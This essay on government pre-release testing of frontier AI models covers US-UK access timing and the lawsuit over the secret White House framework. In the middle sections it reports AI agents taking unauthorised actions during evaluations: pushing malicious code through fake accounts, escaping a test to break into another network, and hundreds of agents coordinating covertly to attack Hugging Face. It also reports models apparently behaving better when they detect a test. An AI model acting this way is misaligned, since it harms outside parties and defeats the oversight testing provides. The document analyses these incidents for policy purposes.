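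On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had told the US government first, though governments everywhere would have wanted early notice. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

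On 2 December, before the announcement, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The centre had learned of the weaknesses from a US government briefing.

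The two companies therefore learned of the discovery first, followed by Washington, London and the public. How long Britain waited is not known. A delay of a few days would hardly matter, because replacing cryptography across a government takes years, but a few months could matter a good deal to a ministry buying equipment with the old algorithms built in. If the weaknesses are serious enough, an intelligence service that knew the method during those months might also be able to read messages that others still thought were safe. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the research did not break RSA-2048, which is widely used in online finance.

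Washington got this head start because the companies made the discovery in their own tests and chose to tell the US government first, not because of secrecy law. Anthropic's choice was perhaps not entirely free, since it had promised after the June export ban to share its threat reports with officials before publishing them. But the companies could presumably have briefed several allied governments on the same day, and the statement doesn't explain why they told Washington first.

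The case also shows that Britain can check some findings without access to a model. A good cryptographer can check the argument for a mathematical weakness without knowing how anyone found it, and GCHQ has plenty of good cryptographers. Once Washington shared enough detail, Britain could judge for itself that the discovery was valid, but it would have had to test Mythos to check an NSA score for the model.

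British officials learned from the briefing about a result that Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government already knew, but Britain still could not tell what else the unreleased models might find. To learn whether the models could find other weaknesses, someone had to use them. Early access would have let British officials use them to check the systems that Britain depends on, some of which no American agency has much reason to examine.

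### Testing at home first, or with a second tester

There is a reasonable case for letting the home government test first. Suppose a new model can break into a type of server that half of the US government uses. Each extra person who knows this before a fix exists could leak it, even an honest tester in a friendly country. American agencies can also get the developer to fix the problem most directly. If they need only a week or two, Britain loses little by waiting.

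The argument weakens as the delay grows. A developer might have a nearly finished model six weeks before its planned release. If the American tests take ten days, UK AISI has 32 days left for its own. If they take 30 days, it has 12, and it may have to leave out the long attacks on simulated networks that revealed the most about Mythos. If they take all six weeks, UK AISI can't start until the day the model is released. A hold that lasts "until the US has tested the model" could lead to any of these outcomes, because it sets no time limit.

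It is also hard to secure American systems separately from everyone else's. Hospitals in Leeds and Chicago run much of the same software, and software companies normally send patches to both. Attackers can then study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so foreign defenders need to install it quickly. A long head start for the US government mainly protects its own unusual networks, while allies whose networks connect to American ones remain exposed.

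The risk of theft does not settle the dispute either. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security could not prevent a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, a spy would do better to attack the company, which holds the weights, than a British tester, who normally only sends questions to the company's servers. Testing with reduced safeguards creates an extra danger if someone steals the tester's login, but the company can limit this by monitoring the account and closing it when the tests end.

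Waiting has benefits, but it also means losing a second opinion. If, for example, American testers missed a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time and British testers missed it 40% of the time, both would miss it only 12% of the time, provided their mistakes were independent. A second opinion helps less if the two teams use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same flaws. In 2024 the teams used different methods, with UK AISI relying mostly on its own hacking challenges.

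More testing also catches rarer behaviour. In July, unauthorised actions occurred in about 8% of UK AISI's runs. A team that made only 20 similar runs would have had an 18% chance of seeing none and might have reported that the models behaved well. After these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its card for Mythos 5.1, citing the recent disclosures about its models' conduct in cyber evaluations.

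The same incident is an argument against having too many testers, or at least careless ones, because UK AISI's arrangements let an AI agent reach a stranger on the open internet. An American official could fairly ask what would have happened if the maintainer had accepted the malicious code. But excluding testers because they are foreign would not fix poor containment. The remedy is better containment, which Anthropic and UK AISI would also need for American testers' models.

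An outside tester is also useful when people agree on the facts but not on what they mean. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers examined the problem again. In Anthropic's simulations, the share of runs with severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1, as Ticong reported. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may have made the models safer, or they may have detected that they were in a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that the newer models more often produced text stating that they were being tested. If detecting the test explains much of the improvement, the models could behave worse with real users than those figures suggest. Anthropic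 has an obvious interest in the explanation that training made its models safer, and a government body with its own transcripts can challenge it.

The American agencies cannot easily do this in public while CAISI's reports are on hold and the NSA's results are secret. UK AISI also withholds some findings, but it now publishes more than the American agencies do. When it loses early access, Americans also lose one of their few sources of government test results on American models.

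A short American head start with a fixed end date would keep most of the security benefit. For example, US agencies could have a new model to themselves for ten days. UK AISI would then get access automatically, unless an official identified a specific unrepaired danger and set a date for lifting the hold. If a model has no unusual hacking ability, the need to secure US systems is barely a reason for a head start, and the two governments could start testing on the same day, as they did in 2024.

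## The dispute over keeping the testing framework secret, August to December 2026

The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models at the start of August 2026. It refused to publish the document, although it had gone through it with the largest AI companies. Senators and campaign groups wrote letters asking for it, and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued to obtain it. On 30 October ONCD replied that every page it had found was exempt from disclosure. By early December no court was publicly known to have ruled on that claim.

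### The letters

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that officials would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. Five Democratic senators wrote to three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials the same day. Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published the letter, which has nine questions. The senators asked what makes a model risky enough to restrict, who decides, whether outside experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can challenge a decision. They also asked about officials' informal requests for changes to a model, with export controls as the possible penalty, and how the government records such requests.

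The senators' main argument was that customers may choose Chinese models if they can't predict whether Washington will cut off American ones. The letter's evidence for this is thin. One Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June ban on Anthropic's models, but share prices rise for many reasons. The senators also pointed out that when OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and broke into another company's network, that company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused to help. The American models' safeguards caused that problem, and publishing the framework would not obviously have fixed it.

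The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No answer is publicly known. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had sent another letter, this time about the industry's influence on the framework. Fortune (2026) had reported in August that a White House official responded to similar criticism by saying the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than the three that had commented on a draft.

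The demand for publication extended beyond Democrats. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release the framework, including the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, on the right. The signatories praised the administration's efforts on AI and accepted that it might need to withhold parts of the framework, but they thought the government had a duty to disclose the review's standards, requirements and structure.

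### The lawsuit

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond. It can withhold only what falls under one of nine exemptions, and it must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau for the text of the framework, the names of its participants and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the same information about Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search. Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in Washington on 1 September.

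Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) requests what the group calls the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", but not the classified benchmark and threshold. Leaving these out made the case easier to win, since judges rarely overrule the government on technical secrets.

Protect Democracy also asked the judge to order a quick release. According to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), new models were going through the review every few weeks, so without a quick release the public would learn about each set of decisions only after it had stopped mattering. Protect Democracy also thought members of Congress should know how the Gold Eagle clearinghouse worked before they voted on whether to extend the legal protection it depends on. A 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and that protection was due to expire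 on 30 September.

On 15 September the two sides told the court that they had narrowed the request to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms companies accept when they join Gold Eagle, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On the same day Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had produced 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework "very partly". The records can't have included the framework itself, because ONCD was still withholding it six weeks later.

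The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the October letter as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement. That may be a little harsh on ONCD, since an agency that agrees to search for records and respond by a certain date doesn't usually give up its right to claim exemptions. But Protect Democracy had dropped part of its request and received none of the records it still sought.

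### ONCD's reasons

The fullest public account of the letter is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). ONCD answered for all four agencies and attached an index describing each record without revealing its contents:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
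| 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security. ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage", which does not match the wording for any of the three levels in the 2009 classification order.

A larger problem is that this exemption covers only properly classified information, and on 3 August a White House official had referred to the framework as unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the document later. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision. But companies had already read the framework, and unless everyone who saw it had a clearance, the government would have to explain why a text it showed to outsiders in August was too dangerous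 to release in October.

Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold what another law protects, and ONCD cited the same 2015 law on sharing cyber information. That law protects threat warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Rules that officials wrote seem unlikely to qualify, except where they repeat something a company told the officials in confidence.

Exemption 5 protects legal advice, internal debate and communications with the president. It fits the draft executive order well, since the draft contains discussion between ONCD and Justice Department lawyers, according to the index. The government cited the draft as its only record on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle, which suggests that it found no separate legal opinion. The exemption fits the framework itself less well. Courts are generally unwilling to let agencies use it to withhold finished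 rules that they are applying, which judges call "secret law". Presidential communications can stay privileged even in final form, but the government showed the framework to several companies.

Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information obtained from a company. ONCD says that AI developers submitted their customer lists for national security purposes, and that officials chose the trusted partners from those lists. Companies normally keep customer lists private, so this is probably the government's strongest claim. But the government itself decided which customers to accept, and a judge might treat that decision differently from the list a company submitted.

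Even without the documents, the index shows that the emails begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and the partial return of Mythos 5, and that they identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. More than a month before its benchmark was due, the government was therefore already telling companies which organisations had clearance. This supports the critics who think the voluntary scheme works like licensing, although clearing a partner for early access is different from approving a public release.

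If the case continues, the judge can read the seven-page framework in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. Judges usually defer to officials on what would harm national security, but they need to defer less when deciding whether a rule about deadlines is a secret at all.

### Questions, thresholds and results

Almost nobody in the dispute, including De Mooy, wants to publish the NSA's test questions, which companies could train their models on.

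The main dissenter is Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director according to a brief by Protect Democracy. The brief says he argued in August that the government should establish public, standardised testing tools, and that the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosure. He wrote after an incident that supports his case, in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a way to communicate with one another during an internal test and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within six weeks OpenAI published a 37-page report, and independent evaluators published their own analysis based on some 1,300 transcripts. Other developers could then look for the same failure in their own systems, but they can't tell whether the government's review covers it.

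Taylor's proposal and the NSA's secrecy are partly compatible. The government could publish the testing software, sample tasks and scoring methods while keeping the real tasks secret. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the method, but not in the real tasks.

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. Publishing it would help companies stay just below it and would reveal to a foreign intelligence service what level of hacking worries the NSA. The rough public screen that De Mooy proposes would largely avoid both problems. It would also cover some models that turn out to be harmless, which is reasonable if the review is short.

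The case for keeping test results secret depends on what they reveal. A report that a model can break into a certain type of router would help attackers until the manufacturer fixes the router, but a statement that officials reviewed the model for 20 days and let it proceed would help them very little. De Mooy therefore wants technical findings classified, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She asks for yearly statistics at a minimum, and for prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction.

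Company confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing anonymous statistics than security is. So few companies make frontier models that even anonymous figures could identify them. If the government reported that it had reviewed eight models in a year and restricted one, competitors would soon work out which. A developer might then prefer not to volunteer its next model for testing. On the other hand, two leading companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and their investors would want to know if the government had restricted a major product. Officials, developers and early partners might know about such a restriction before the people buying the shares did.

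### Participants and rules

A spy could use the list of trusted partners to find out which banks, utilities and software companies have a powerful hacking model, then break into whichever has the weakest security. But Anthropic named its main partners for Mythos Preview in April, presumably with their permission, and the government could ask its own trusted partners for the same permission.

Businesses that aren't on the list have a reason to want it published. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June ban. He said in a declaration for Protect Democracy that he didn't know whether his competitors had early access and had no way to find out or to apply. Tom Chavez, who founds and funds start-ups, argued in another declaration that secret rules favour established companies because new ones have no government-relations department to find out what the rules are.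 *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar point about developers of open models, whom the White House had largely left out of its August preview.

Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would answer much of this complaint without naming anyone. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST write the criteria in consultation with the NSA and CISA, and base them on what an organisation does. A regional water company could then see whether it qualified. Officials could also release the partners' names once a model is on general sale, when early access no longer gives anyone an advantage.

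The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules of procedure. Officials have not publicly explained what harm publishing them would cause. Details of where the models are stored and who can access them might help a thief, and a description of the evidence that officials consider might hint at the threshold, but officials could black out those sentences. ONCD says it can't reasonably separate any part of the seven pages for release, which is hard to believe because people who attended the August meetings have already described several of the provisions to reporters.

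Lawmakers have the most practical need to see the rules. Josh Becker, a California state senator, was working on a bill to set AI standards on cybersecurity, model autonomy and model theft. He complained in a declaration that the legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". California might therefore unknowingly pass requirements that duplicate or contradict the federal ones. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check the safety of AI systems, said investors can estimate the cost of burdensome rules but not of rules they have no way of knowing. He has a financial interest in learning what those companies will need to test, but his point would apply to any investor.

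### Favouritism, compulsion and no role at all

Some critics worry mainly about who applies the rules. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that this administration has set companies against one another for favourable treatment and has retaliated against an AI company that limited the use of its technology. He is referring to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, on which the courts have disagreed. Whatever the outcome of that case, secret rules make unfair treatment harder to detect. If officials held one company's model for 30 days and a rival's for five, outsiders would need the rules to assess whether the difference was justified, and without them even the company that waited longer might not know it had grounds for complaint.

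Publishing the framework would not stop officials from favouring some companies when they apply it, and it would not require any company to take part. In a second letter, sent to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. They argued that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose.

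A compulsory scheme would probably have to be more open than the present one, because the government can't fairly punish companies for breaking rules they can't read. Congress would have to write the main requirements into a public law, and an agency would normally publish the details for comment. Trump's order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, and this may therefore have made secrecy easier by letting officials treat the framework as an arrangement with willing partners.

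People who think the government should have no role in testing frontier models would argue that developers already test their models and have customers and reputations to lose. They would add that once officials hold an unreleased model, they can ask for changes that no law requires, and that publishing the procedure might only make that power look respectable. This argument is persuasive on the risk of abuse but weaker on classified knowledge, because a company can't gain the NSA's experience of real intrusions by running more tests.

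In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only as a single law that overrides the states' various rules. In its second letter, ARI instead asks for a federal minimum that states can exceed. Trump says he opposes regulating AI, which Marcus finds hard to reconcile with a secret process for reviewing models before release.

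### Ways to check a secret test

De Mooy's proposals would keep the questions secret but make the procedure public. A review could end in one of five ways: the developer proceeds, proceeds with conditions, releases the model to a limited group, waits for a fixed period while officials gather more evidence, or faces a restriction under a named law. Officials would give the company written reasons, with only narrow security redactions, and the company could appeal to a different authority. These measures would help a company that thinks officials misjudged its model, but not the public if officials and the company were both satisfied with a careless test.

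Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, which leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch errors. Her main proposal is for the defence department to appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

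The assessors would need to recheck most of the models. Suppose the NSA judged 20 in a year and got two wrong. An assessor who rechecked five at random would have only a 45% chance of finding at least one mistake. With so few frontier models, rechecking all of them seems feasible, though it would use up some of the 30 days. A harder problem is that the research centres depend on the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the developers.

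Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, could examine classified records without releasing them. De Mooy would require officials to notify an inspector general or Congress if they failed to publish the promised reports, and repeated failures would send the scheme back to Congress for renewal. The NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department each have an inspector general, but the White House offices do not, so inspectors general can review less of the work as more of it moves to the White House. The index from ONCD, one of those offices, covers emails about trusted partners, and CAISI officials now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

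Some congressional committees already review classified information. The Senate Intelligence Committee oversees the NSA, and its vice chairman, Mark Warner, was one of the five senators who wrote in August. Its members could ask to see the threshold, the scores and the reasons for each decision. They could then tell the public whether they were satisfied, but not why. If members of only one party issued a warning without giving evidence, the other party could easily dismiss it.

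Officials could also make it possible to detect whether they had changed a threshold to suit a particular company. Before each round of tests, they could publish a cryptographic hash of the full scoring rules, as Anthropic did with its reports on unrepaired software flaws. An inspector or a judge could then check, even years later, that officials had used those rules. Publishing a hash would take little effort, though it would not show whether the rules were any good.

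### Bills in Congress

De Mooy describes two bills in Congress that would create some of these checks. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with a public threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in Biden's 2023 order. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Neither is known to have become law.

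Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another AI bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation on 7 October, though these are not yet a bill. She wants the federal government to have a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reports that she and Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and the science adviser Michael Kratsios to ask for a comprehensive approach to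 AI safety and cyber threats.

The yearly bills that authorise intelligence spending may be a more promising route, since Congress passes them regularly and the committees that write them can see classified material. In *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), Senator Warner called the June order partly a "rehash" of proposals that his committee had put in each of its last three such bills. A requirement to report test results to the committee would fit more easily in one of these bills than in a general law on AI, but the public would still learn only what the committee was allowed to publish and chose to publish.
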